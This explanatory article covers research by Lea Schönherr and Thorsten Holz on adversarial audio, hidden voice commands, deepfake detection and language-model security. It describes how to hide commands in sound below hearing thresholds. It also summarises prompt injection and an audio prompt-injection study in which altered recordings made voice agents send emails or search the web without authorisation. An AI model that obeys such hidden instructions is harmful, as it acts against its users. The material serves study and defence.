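# The research of Lea Schönherr and Thorsten Holz on adversarial audio, deepfakes and language model security

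## Who are Lea Schönherr and Thorsten Holz, and what do they study?

Lea Schönherr and Thorsten Holz are German computer security researchers. Since 2018 they have published together on attacks against machine learning systems, which are software that learns its behaviour from example data. They study voice commands hidden in ordinary sound, how to recognise images and voices generated by neural networks, and the security of large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Schönherr works at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken. Holz is a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum.

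### Careers and co-authors

Schönherr came to security from engineering. According to her CISPA profile, she studied biomedical engineering in Mannheim and then electrical engineering at Ruhr University Bochum, where she began a doctorate in 2015 under Dorothea Kolossa, in the Cognitive Signal Processing group. Signal processing is the mathematics of measurements that vary over time or space, such as sound. Her earliest papers were about identifying speakers from sound and video together. She finished her doctorate in 2021 with a thesis on speech and speaker recognition that withstands attack, stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher, and has been tenure-track faculty at CISPA since 2022.

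Holz is a systems security researcher who looks for flaws in software as it runs on real machines and designs protections against them. He wrote his diploma thesis at Aachen on honeypots (computers that researchers set up to attract attackers), took his doctorate at Mannheim in 2009 and joined the faculty at Bochum in April 2010, where he became a full professor. When CISPA (2021) announced his move to Saarbrücken for 1 October of that year, it described him as an expert on reverse engineering and the automated search for vulnerabilities, and did not mention machine learning. In *I chose science*, an interview with Theobald (2022), he named machine learning as one of his three fields, alongside software security and mobile networks. He counted a software security project from the Diesel emissions scandal among the most exciting of recent years. His team analysed engine control software without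 access to the source code and worked out the conditions under which it changed or switched off exhaust cleaning. Holz has since returned to Bochum, where, according to the Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP)*, he is one of six directors and responsible for system security.

The two researchers' best-known machine learning papers date from their years at Bochum. Their team released its hidden-command attack in 2018 and its study of generated images in 2020. WaveFake, a collection of generated speech for testing detectors, followed in November 2021. Schönherr, who was still at Bochum, wrote that paper with Joel Frank as her only co-author. Holz had just left Bochum and was not involved. The work on language models began with a February 2023 preprint on programs that write code, when both were at CISPA.

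*Lea Schönherr*, her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists 27 conference and journal papers as of February 2026, twelve of them with Holz. Kolossa co-wrote all of Schönherr and Holz's joint speech papers. Frank led the image study and WaveFake. Asja Fischer worked on the image study and most of the later research into generated media. Thorsten Eisenhofer has contributed to every line of research, from hidden commands to the confidentiality of data in language model applications. Mario Fritz, a machine learning researcher at CISPA, began working with them on the language model papers; Holz had already pointed to his and Fritz's shared interests in his interview with Theobald.

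### Adversarial examples

A neural network is a function, y = F(x). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the air pressure at each instant of a recording. The output y is another list of numbers, such as a probability for each possible label. Adjustable numbers called weights determine what F does. Instead of choosing the weights by hand, engineers use a training procedure that takes pairs of inputs and correct outputs and adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the correct ones.

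Training of this kind fixes how F behaves on the training examples and, with luck, on similar inputs, but nobody has checked how it behaves on others. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, trace the weakness to this gap, because a function with so many free parameters has blind spots that a person would not suspect. An attacker can search for these blind spots by adding a small perturbation δ to an ordinary input x. If x + δ looks or sounds almost the same to a person but produces a different output, it is called an adversarial example. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output will do, so the condition is F(x + δ) ≠ F(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the output y′ in advance and needs F(x + δ) = y′, which is harder and usually more useful. For example, an attacker may be able to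 unlock a door by making a speech recogniser transcribe a chosen command, rather than just mishear a sentence.

A change too slight to notice can have a large effect on how a network labels a picture. A very simple network might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, add up the products, and label the picture a stop sign if the total is above zero. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a stop sign has a total of 0.5. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 1. The total falls to −0.5 and the network no longer labels the picture a stop sign, although no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range. Random changes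 of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the total by about 0.01, so everyday noise seldom fools a network, and an attacker has to know in which direction to change each pixel.

In a network with many layers those directions are not visible from the weights alone, but the method that engineers use for training supplies them. Training relies on a loss L, a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the desired one. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the change in the loss for a slight increase in that weight. A training step moves every weight w a little way downhill:

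w ← w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here α, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The attacker leaves the weights as they are and takes the slopes with respect to the input:

x ← x − α · ∂L/∂x

The loss now measures the distance between the current output F(x) and the attacker's target y′. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂x is the product of ∂L/∂F(x), the effect of the output on the loss, and ∂F(x)/∂x, the effect of the input on the output. A computer calculates these slopes from the last layer back to the first, a procedure called backpropagation. The attacker updates the input, runs the network again and computes new slopes, repeating until the target output appears or a set number of rounds has passed. The resulting perturbation may not be the smallest possible, but Schönherr and colleagues point out that this hardly hinders the attacker, who needs only one that works.

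The attacker also limits the size of the change δ, because otherwise the procedure could turn the photograph into something else. A common rule for images is that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount ε, and after each step the attacker trims any larger change back to that limit. A suitable limit for sound has to account for human hearing, which is far more sensitive to some changes than to others.

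### What the attacker knows, and how to test a defence

An attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient. An attack by someone who has the weights and knows how the network's parts fit together is called a white-box attack. The 2018 attack on speech recognition was a white-box attack on Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser that anyone can download and inspect. Companies seldom publish the details of their own systems, so an outsider usually faces a black box, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs.

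A black-box attacker can still estimate slopes by changing the input slightly, sending it again and recording how the output changes. With 10,000 pixels, testing each one separately takes about 10,000 queries for a single step, so practical attacks change many pixels at once, which gives only a rough estimate. The attacker can also train a substitute network on the target's answers, run a white-box attack on the substitute and try the result on the real system. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to share some weaknesses. White-box results are therefore best read as evidence that a weakness exists. They don't establish how easily an outsider could exploit it in a commercial product, a question that Schönherr and colleagues expressly left aside.

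Tests of a defence should make the opposite assumption, that the attacker knows a great deal. Suppose a company places a filter D in front of its network F, so that the system computes F(D(x)). Adversarial examples made for the unprotected network may now fail, and the company may measure an attack success rate near zero, but only for attackers who don't know about the filter. An adaptive attacker searches for a δ that makes F(D(x + δ)) produce the target. If the filter rounds off pixel values and so has no useful gradient, the attacker can compute one using a smooth approximation of the filter. If it adds random noise, the attacker can average over many random draws. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century, judging ciphers on the assumption that the enemy knows everything except the key. A defence can pass a test against an adaptive attacker without stopping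 every attack, if it forces the attacker to use perturbations that people notice.

### Schönherr's reasons for building attacks

Schönherr also justifies her own work mainly by the need for such tests. *Know your enemy* (Theobald, 2023) sums up her approach: to stay ahead of attackers, researchers have to think like them and try every weakness they can think of before someone else does. Her main example there is a self-driving car, whose software could mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign because of a few altered pixels. Her present-day example is the filtering of spam and malicious software, which attackers constantly rework to get past the filter. Retraining the filter each time is slow and expensive. An old trick might also start to work again, because a network that learns from new data sometimes loses what it had learned from old data, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

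Schönherr was more reserved about hidden voice commands, the attacks that made her name. She told Theobald that they had not been a major security problem so far. In the first experiments, the team fed its files straight into the recogniser, and anyone who can get that close to a device usually has easier ways to tamper with it. The team later succeeded with sound played through a loudspeaker, but voice assistants had begun to ask for a second confirmation before a purchase, and she thought the attacks probably took too much effort for real attackers. "The potential for abuse is nevertheless there," she added. Her argument is stronger for spam and malware, where attackers are already active, than for voice assistants, where it rests on possible harm and on what the attacks reveal about neural networks.

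In the same conversation she announced that she would also look for inputs that lead code-writing models to produce insecure code, and study how models forget. Both directions have since led to publications. Her group's stated aims are now broader. According to CISPA's *Research Group Schönherr*, it studies attacks on machine learning systems in actual use, especially those that process audio, speech and text, gives privacy the same weight as security, and develops detection methods and countermeasures for deepfakes and adversarial examples. Its 2026 papers include one on how well detectors of generated images withstand attacks, one on confidentiality in systems of agents and one on the security of networks of agents. Two more are on fuzzing, which means feeding a program automatically generated inputs until it fails, and which is also a main topic of Holz's research.

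### Language models and agents

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

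An agent is a language model connected to tools. If a user asks it to summarise their unread email, the model writes a request to open the inbox. A program carries out the request and adds the emails to the model's input, and the model may then make another request, such as to send a reply. The user's instructions and the strangers' emails are therefore in the same text, and nothing in the basic design reliably separates instructions from other content. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions in a message or web page that the model will later process.

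Gradients are harder to use in attacks on text than in the pixel example, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. An attacker may write persuasive sentences instead, without using gradients. It still matters whether attackers know how a system works or can only send it inputs, and a defence still needs to be tested against someone who knows about it.

### The frequency spectrum

For sound and images the attacker or defender has a further choice, which is how to represent the input. A recording stores a sound as a series of air pressure values, often 16,000 per second for speech. The same sound can also take the form of a sum of pure tones, each with its own frequency and strength, and the list of those strengths is its frequency spectrum. The standard tool for computing it is the discrete Fourier transform. For N values x₀ to x_N₋₁ it gives

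X_k = Σ xₙ · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

The computer multiplies the recording by a wave that completes k cycles over the recording's length, then sums the products. If the recording contains that wave, the products add up to a large number; otherwise they mostly cancel out.

Engineers cut a speech recording into short overlapping frames and compute a spectrum for each, because a single spectrum for a whole sentence would blur its sounds together. With frames of 400 values, or a fortieth of a second, the frequencies lie 40 hertz (cycles per second) apart. The recogniser that Schönherr and colleagues attacked takes the logarithm of the strength at each frequency as its input. Human hearing also depends on frequency, and a loud tone can make a quieter one of similar frequency inaudible. A frequency spectrum therefore shows both what the recogniser will process and where a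 listener is likely to miss a change.

An image also has a spectrum, measured over distance instead of time. Low frequencies describe brightness that changes gradually, as in a clear sky, and high frequencies describe sharp edges and fine texture such as hair. The transform runs both across and down the image, and the result can be viewed as a picture with one point for each combination of horizontal and vertical frequency.

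This form can expose regular patterns that the eye misses. For example, an image of 256 by 256 pixels might contain a faint chessboard pattern, with pixels alternately one brightness level too high and one too low. Hardly anyone would see it, but in the spectrum the 65,536 small deviations add up to 65,536 at a single point, where random noise of the same strength would typically contribute about 256. The 2020 image study looked for traces of this sort, left by the way neural networks assemble a picture.

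## How can a voice command be hidden in ordinary sound, and what stops it?

An attacker can hide a command in a recording by adding noise that a speech recogniser transcribes as words, while a listener hears at most faint interference. Schönherr and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 on the recogniser Kaldi. Kaldi transcribes one of their altered recordings, a news sentence about a union's plan to buy United Airlines, as "deactivate security camera and unlock front door". Members of the same group later made such recordings work through a loudspeaker, though only occasionally, and then built a recogniser that forces the attacker to add audible noise.

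### Kaldi and the hearing threshold

Kaldi turns speech into text in three steps. It first computes the frequency spectrum of each short frame of the recording. A neural network then estimates how probable each speech sound, or phone, is in each frame. Finally, a search combines these estimates with a dictionary and a model of likely word sequences to find the most probable sentence. Many researchers use Kaldi. Schönherr and colleagues partly reverse engineered the firmware of an Amazon Echo and found evidence that it used Kaldi too.

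The attack uses the same model of human hearing as MP3 compression. An MP3 encoder makes files smaller by discarding sound that people cannot hear, either because it is too quiet or because a louder sound of similar frequency masks it. The encoder uses these two effects to calculate a hearing threshold for every moment and frequency of a recording. The attacker adds noise below this threshold, a technique the 2018 paper calls psychoacoustic hiding.

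### How the attack works

The attacker first decides where in the recording each sound of the command should go. People can say the same sentence quickly or slowly, so many different sequences of phones lead Kaldi to the same text, and the attacker can choose whichever is easiest to produce. Forced alignment, which is normally used in training to match a known text to a recording, finds the timing at which the command best fits the sounds already there. If it finds no fit, the attacker spreads the command evenly over the recording. Either way, the attacker then has the phone probabilities that the network should output for each frame.

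The attack then changes the recording step by step along the gradient, as in the image example above. The network's input is a set of frequency strengths, however, and the attacker needs a sound file. Schönherr and colleagues therefore treated the feature extraction, the step that computes those strengths, as additional layers of the network. Each of its operations has a simple derivative, so the chain rule carries the gradient all the way back to the air pressure values. If χ stands for the frequency strengths computed from the recording x, then

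∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂F(χ) · ∂F(χ)/∂χ · ∂χ/∂x

Hearing thresholds enter at this point. For each time t and frequency k, the program takes the hearing threshold H and the level D of the change made so far, both in decibels, and computes how much further the change may grow:

Φ*(t, k) = H(t, k) − D(t, k) + λ

The attacker sets λ, the number of decibels by which the change may exceed the threshold. The program calculates Φ*, the number of decibels left before the change reaches that limit. It replaces negative values of Φ* with zero, rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the gradient by the results. It also multiplies the gradient by a rescaled copy of the thresholds, H, which steers the changes towards places where the threshold is high. If the threshold at one point is 30 decibels and λ is 20, a change of 25 decibels can still grow, but at 50 decibels the gradient at that point becomes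 zero. A λ of 20 gives the attacker considerable freedom, because 20 decibels correspond to a tenfold difference in amplitude.

### What each part contributed

The paper measures success by word error rate, the standard score for speech recognisers:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words in the reference text, and S, D and I are the numbers of words that the recogniser replaced, left out and added. The reference is the attacker's command, so 0% means the attack succeeded completely. The rate can exceed 100%. If the command has seven words and Kaldi returns fourteen, none of which match, it has replaced seven and added seven, so the rate is 200%.

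The paper measures audible noise by averaging how many decibels the change exceeds the hearing threshold by, over all times and frequencies, counting points below the threshold as zero. The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the explanation and results fit this reading. The team built up the attack in three stages on about 70 recordings of people reading newspaper text, with 500 gradient steps for each.

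| Version of the attack | Word error rate against the command | Audible noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| With hearing thresholds (λ = 20) | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| With thresholds and forced alignment | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

The thresholds made the noise quieter but caused many of the commands to fail. Forced alignment made some of them work again and reduced the noise further, because the attack had less to change.

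The average word error rate of 36% differs from the paper's headline of success in "up to 98%" of cases partly because a few complete failures, with error rates above 100%, can outweigh many perfect results in the average. The 98% also matches a separate, more generous test. The team paired speech recordings with commands at random, set λ to 40 and allowed up to 5,000 steps, stopping as soon as Kaldi returned the exact command. Only 2 of 100 attempts failed. The headline therefore applies to a setting that allows changes up to a hundred times the threshold in amplitude. With λ at zero and 1,000 steps, the average error on speech was 129%.

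The command also had to be short relative to the recording. Errors rose with the number of phones (individual speech sounds) per second, and the team recommended about four. Within these limits, the attack took under two minutes on a desktop processor for a ten-second file.

### What listeners noticed

Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to write down what they heard in original and altered recordings. The listeners, none of them native English speakers, made errors in 12.59% of the words in the originals and 12.61% in the altered versions. Nobody understood the hidden command or recognised the added noise as speech, even when the team played the noise alone.

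In a second test, listeners rated sound quality and could compare each version with the original. The 27 whose answers counted preferred the versions made with hearing thresholds to those made without, but usually rated the original higher than both. "Inaudible" is therefore too strong for these changes. The listeners did not understand the command and probably would not have suspected one, but many could hear a change in the sound.

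In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues used a similar method and came closer to inaudibility. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser that uses a single network to turn frequency strengths into text. Their program first searched for any small change that produced the target sentence, then pushed that change below the masking threshold. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings. Listeners who heard a single recording reported noise in 23% of the altered ones and 19% of the originals, a difference that could be due to chance. When listeners heard both versions, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

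### Playing the attack in a room

Both attacks were white-box, and both teams fed their files directly into the recogniser. Playing a file through a loudspeaker in a room changes the sound considerably, because the microphone also picks up echoes from walls and furniture. The room impulse response h lists how strongly the sound arrives after each delay. The microphone receives x * h, the sum of the delayed and weakened copies of the recording x. An attacker seldom knows h, since it depends on the shape of the room and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone.

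Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, dealt with this by optimising for many simulated rooms at once. Their program looks for the recording x′ that makes the command y′ most probable on average over rooms h:

x′ = arg max E_h [P(y′ | x * h)]

The attack picks a simulated room at random, with its own dimensions, echo time, and loudspeaker and microphone positions. It takes ten gradient steps, then picks another room. A ten-second recording needs up to 2,000 steps and about 80 minutes.

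The team then played the recordings in real rooms, again with Kaldi as the target. In a laboratory measuring about eight by seven metres, with the loudspeaker and microphone about three metres apart, at best 5 of 20 recordings produced the exact command. When the team added hearing thresholds, at most 2 of 20 worked. Longer echoes also reduced success. In a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, 1 or 2 of 20 worked when nothing stood between the loudspeaker and microphone. One recording worked even with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open.

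Schönherr and colleagues also conclude that an attacker does better without tailoring the recording to a particular room. Average word error rates support this, but each method produced the exact command in the same number of recordings, 6 of 60 across speech, music and birdsong. The more useful result is that the attacker doesn't need access to the room. Someone who can prepare and test many recordings in advance needs only one that works, so a low success rate is less reassuring than it seems.

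Qin and colleagues tested the same idea only in simulated rooms. Recordings made without regard to rooms all failed there, while those optimised for rooms succeeded about 63% of the time, or 50% when also optimised for masking. They acknowledge that the recordings did not fully work through a real loudspeaker. Optimising for rooms also made the changes audible again. Listeners reported noise in 83% of the recordings optimised for both rooms and masking, compared with 6% of the originals. The two teams attacked different recognisers, so their rates are not directly comparable, but both had to give up much of the concealment to make the commands work despite echoes.

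### Dompteur: forcing the attack into the audible range

If an attack is hidden in sound that people cannot hear, a recogniser could discard that sound first. In 2018 the team tried this by encoding its altered recordings as MP3s. This garbled the hidden command, but Kaldi did not recover the original sentence either, because it had not been trained on MP3-encoded audio.

In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) retrained Kaldi on filtered sound. Their system removes everything below the hearing threshold and all frequencies outside 200 to 7,000 hertz, a range that covers most of the human voice. It can also remove sound up to a chosen margin above the threshold. The researchers accept that attacks will remain possible, so they aim to make any successful attack audible.

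With no margin, the filter reduces accuracy only slightly. Ordinary Kaldi misrecognised 5.90% of words in normal speech, and Dompteur misrecognised 6.10%. Dompteur's error rose to 7.37% with a margin of 12 decibels and 7.83% with 14. The experiments also suggest that ordinary Kaldi relies on sound that people cannot hear, because its error rose to 8.74% when the researchers removed that sound without retraining the system.

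They then tested the defence against an adaptive attacker, who computed gradients through both filters. The attacker tried to insert the command "send secret financial report" into 50 short recordings, running the attack four times on each and keeping the successful version with the least noise.

| Target | Successful attacks | Speech level relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack with psychoacoustic hiding | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
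| Dompteur, no margin | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, 6 dB margin | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, 12 dB margin | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, 14 dB margin | 0 of 50 | – |

A negative value means that the noise was stronger than the speech. Without a margin, the filter stopped none of the adaptive attacks and made them only about 5 decibels noisier. The paper's headline figure of 24.33 decibels of additional noise compares ordinary Kaldi with the filter at a 12-decibel margin, where only two recordings succeeded. The trend across the whole table is better evidence that the filter makes attacks noisier.

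In an online test, 355 participants clearly distinguished the attacks on Dompteur from both the originals and the attacks on ordinary Kaldi, but they heard noise rather than the words of the command. The defence therefore helps most when someone is within earshot and becomes suspicious. Eisenhofer and colleagues fed all files directly into the recogniser. They expect that playing the files in a room would force the attacker to add even more noise, so a smaller margin might suffice, but they did not test this.

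Dompteur protects a trained recogniser against altered recordings, but attackers can also target the training data. Aghakhani and colleagues, including Schönherr and Holz, did this in VENOMAVE. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe this kind of attack as manipulating the data so that any model trained on it will later misclassify particular inputs.

Voice assistants can also activate by mistake, without any attacker. For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Holz and colleagues played television shows, news and other recordings to eleven smart speakers and found hundreds of sounds that activated a device even though nobody had said its wake word.

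### Speech enhancement

Schönherr has since applied psychoacoustic hiding to speech enhancement, the software that removes background noise in hearing aids and phone calls. Older programs could do little more than turn frequencies up or down, but neural networks can change speech far more. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) asked whether an attacker could make such a network output a different sentence. Here the victim is the person listening to the cleaned-up sound.

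They compared attacks on three models built on the same type of network, using 100 pairs of sentences and full knowledge of each model. The first model predicts the clean speech directly. With a moderate limit on the perturbation, which carried about a twentieth of the recording's energy, the model's output differed from the attacker's sentence in 20% of words. The second model predicts a filter and applies it to the recording. It was almost as easy to manipulate, with an error of 23%. The third is a diffusion model, which starts from a noisy version of the recording and cleans it up in many steps, adding random noise at each. Under the same limit, its output differed from the attacker's sentence in 80% of words.

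The diffusion model was more resistant, but with no limit on the perturbation the error fell to 47%, and to 27% when the researchers also fixed the random noise in advance. The further drop suggests that randomness accounts for part of the protection. Makarov and colleagues report no adaptive attack that averages over several random draws at each step, so calling the robustness inherent goes somewhat beyond their evidence.

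### Current recognisers and language models that take speech

Results on Kaldi do not automatically apply to newer recognisers, which work differently. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) make this point about successive generations of the technology in *Hearing the Unspoken*. Their own attack targets Wav2Vec 2.0, a widely used network from 2020, and works while a person is still speaking. It takes the first few seconds of speech, uses a language model to predict how the sentence will continue, and generates three seconds of noise to match the prediction in about 0.6 seconds. The recogniser's word error rate rose from 2% to 35.6%, although the speech had a hundred times the energy of the noise. The attack shows that newer recognisers remain fragile, but unlike the 2018 attack, it garbles the transcript without planting a command.

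Attackers can hide instructions in recordings given to language models that accept speech. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, altered recordings so that the model would write the attacker's instruction into its reply and then act on it, though the user might only have asked for a summary of a meeting or the name of a song. The average success rate across 13 models ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the type of misbehaviour, on user requests the attacker had not seen in advance. One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control.

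The attack also worked on commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. Chen and colleagues prepared recordings using openly available versions of the models, then sent them to the companies' services. The recordings made two agents use tools without authorisation, for example to search the web or send emails, in 58% and 65% of attempts. The rate was 41% on a third agent, for which the researchers had only a smaller related model. These attackers still need the model or a close relative of it, but they no longer need a loudspeaker. Feeding a file directly into the model is now realistic because people give such systems recordings from strangers, including online videos and meeting audio.

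The method of concealment has also changed. Chen and colleagues disguised their changes as the natural echo of a room. They did not test psychoacoustic hiding, saying that simple filters remove it. This fits the Dompteur experiments, in which the original 2018 attack failed completely until the researchers adapted it to the filter. Chen and colleagues measured their changes as quiet, but they used a copy of the recording that already had echo as the reference, so their measurements leave out the echo itself.

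Two other studies trace much of the weakness to the audio encoder, the part that converts sound into a form the language model can use. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) found a single perturbation that steers Qwen2-Audio across different recordings and speakers. They did not need access to the language model behind the encoder. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports success rates of up to 96% against models that process sound, video and text together. Its attacks seldom carried over from one model to another, and the paper leaves playback in real rooms to future work.

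Chen and colleagues tried several defences. Warning the model about such attacks in its instructions made little difference in most cases. Filtering the recording and checking whether the model's output changed was barely better than guessing. The most successful method compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request, and caught 93% of the attacks. When the attacker adapted by reducing the model's attention to the recording, the detection rate fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

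## Can software or people recognise generated images and voices?

Software can recognise generated images and voices almost perfectly if its training examples came from the same generator. It does much worse with other generators, and an attacker can defeat it with small changes to an image. People do little better than guessing. Schönherr, Holz and their colleagues have studied detection by both software and people, starting in 2020 with images from generative adversarial networks, the leading technique at the time.

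### Generative adversarial networks and upsampling

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a short list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real photographs and generated images and estimates which are real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, until the generated images closely resemble the photographs.

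The generator starts with a small grid of values and enlarges it in several stages, usually doubling its width and height each time. This is called upsampling, and the simplest method copies each value into the new pixels beside it. If a row of the small grid contains the repeating wave 1, 0, −1, 0, copying turns it into 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0. The longer row still contains the original wave, which now repeats every eight pixels. But the jumps between the copied values add a finer wave, which completes three cycles in the same eight pixels and has 41% of the original's strength.

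Every wave in the small grid gains a companion of this kind. If the enlarged wave has a frequency of f cycles per pixel, its companion is at ½ − f, whatever the picture shows. Slow waves dominate most pictures, so their companions collect at high frequencies, and repeated doubling spreads them in a regular grid across the spectrum. Smoothing weakens the companions. Replacing each pixel with an average of itself and its two neighbours, weighted 1:2:1, reduces the companion in the example from 41% to 7% of the original's strength. An average over five pixels, weighted 1:4:6:4:1, reduces it to about 1%.

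### The 2020 frequency study

Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, looked for such traces with the discrete cosine transform, which is also part of JPEG compression. It works like the Fourier transform but uses only cosines. For an image of N₁ by N₂ pixels with brightness I(x, y), it computes

D(k₁, k₂) = c · Σ Σ I(x, y) · cos[π(x + ½)k₁ / N₁] · cos[π(y + ½)k₂ / N₂]

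The sums run over all pixels, and c is a scaling factor. Each D gives the strength of one combination of horizontal and vertical frequency. In photographs, power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so there is very little at high frequencies, where artefacts are easiest to see.

The team averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each source. The average spectrum of faces from StyleGAN, a leading network at the time, had a grid of bright points and more high-frequency content than that of the photographs used to train it. The team then compared four networks trained on pictures of dogs: BigGAN, ProGAN, StyleGAN and SN-DCGAN. Their spectra often had a grid too.

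To test whether upsampling was the cause, the researchers trained StyleGAN three times on photographs of bedrooms, once with plain copying and once with each of the two kinds of smoothing. The artefacts weakened as the smoothing became stronger. This is good evidence that upsampling contributes, but later researchers have also blamed other parts of the networks.

The traces were strong enough for a linear model, which only computes a weighted sum, to sort all 10,000 test images correctly into real faces and StyleGAN faces. The same kind of model reached 75.78% accuracy when it worked on pixels instead of frequencies. A harder test was to identify whether an image was a real photograph or which of four GANs had generated it. A small neural network working on frequencies was right for 99.64% of bedroom images and 99.07% of celebrity faces. An earlier network with about fifty times as many weights,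 working on pixels, reached 98.33% and 99.70%.

These results are for clean images. The team repeated the five-way bedroom test after altering about half of the images:

| Alteration | Frequencies, trained on clean images | Frequencies, trained on altered images | Pixels, trained on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring | 61.42% | 93.61% | 88.23% |
| Cropping | 83.52% | 98.83% | 97.82% |
| JPEG compression | 71.86% | 94.83% | 78.67% |
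| Random noise | 48.99% | 89.56% | 78.18% |
| Combination of all four | 67.76% | 90.77% | 73.32% |

Accuracy on the altered images alone must have been lower than the figures in the first column, since about half the test images were unaltered. Training on altered images restored most of the lost accuracy, and detection from frequencies was then more accurate than detection from pixels in every case. However, the training images had the same kinds of alteration as the test images, which an operator can't count on.

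### Do the artefacts always expose a generated image?

The paper argued that the method would remain usable because it relied on a basic property of "today's GANs". Frank went further in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's July 2020 press release, *Recognising fake images using frequency analysis*, calling the artefacts a structural problem of all deep learning algorithms and saying the team assumed they "will always tell us whether the image is a deep-fake image".

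Holz and Fischer later worked on a study that contradicts this prediction. In *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022) compared five GANs with five diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. All ten were trained on the same collection of bedroom photographs. The GANs all left clear artefacts, mostly a regular grid. Four of the five diffusion models left almost none, even though they also use upsampling. The exception was latent diffusion, the design behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. It produces a compressed version of the image and then expands it with a separate network, which was trained against a discriminator. Its grid was visible but fainter than those of the GANs.

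The diffusion models instead produced too little high-frequency content. Ricker and colleagues attribute this to training. Fine detail appears in the last few denoising steps, which are the hardest to learn, and the usual training objective gives them relatively little weight.

The study also tested three existing detectors made for GAN images, though not the 2020 classifier itself. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real photographs, the best detector caught 99.7% of GAN images, 25.7% of images from the five diffusion models, and about 3% of images from Midjourney v5, a commercial generator. A simple frequency-based classifier, modelled on the 2020 experiments, also did considerably worse on diffusion images than on GAN images.

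Diffusion images are still detectable. After Ricker and colleagues retrained one detector on them, it was almost perfect at detecting images from the generators used in training. A version trained on all five diffusion models also detected 94% of GAN images, while one trained on all five GANs detected only 26% of diffusion images. The researchers suggest that GAN artefacts are so easy to learn that a detector trained on them does not learn the subtler traces common to both families.

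Frequencies also remain useful for detecting generated images. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) describes several newer detectors based on them. One of these, FIRE, uses the fact that diffusion models struggle to reconstruct the middle frequencies of real photographs, and it reached 100% accuracy on well-known data sets. The 2020 study was right that the spectrum can reveal generated images, but the pattern it found does not appear in all of them.

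### WaveFake and generated voices

Frank and Schönherr (2021) then took the same approach to speech in *WaveFake*. The figures here refer to the version of their collection with 117,985 clips, about 196 hours. Another version has 104,885 clips. The difference of 13,100 equals the number of English recordings they started from, so the larger version probably includes one more network's copy of them all.

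Most of the clips are copies of real speech. The researchers converted each recording into a Mel spectrogram, a table of frequency strengths over time with finer detail at low frequencies, where human hearing is more precise. A neural network called a vocoder then turned the table back into sound. Speech generators commonly use a vocoder as their last step, so the copies contain its traces. Because the words and timing match the original, researchers can compare real and generated versions of the same sentence.

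The English originals come from one woman reading non-fiction books, and the Japanese originals are 5,000 sentences read by another woman. Frank and Schönherr used six vocoder designs. Five were GANs: MelGAN, its Multi-band and Full-band variants, Parallel WaveGAN and HiFi-GAN. The sixth, WaveGlow, uses a different training method. The collection also includes 16,283 new English phrases generated from text. The spectra of the copies differed from those of the originals mainly at high frequencies, although listeners would generally not hear the difference.

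The paper provides two detectors as baselines. The first summarises the frequencies in each short stretch of sound and fits two statistical models, one to real speech and one to generated speech. Each is a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a blend of bell curves. The detector then computes

Λ(X) = log p(X | real) − log p(X | generated)

and a high value means that the recording X fits real speech better. The second detector, RawNet2, is a neural network that works directly on the sound wave.

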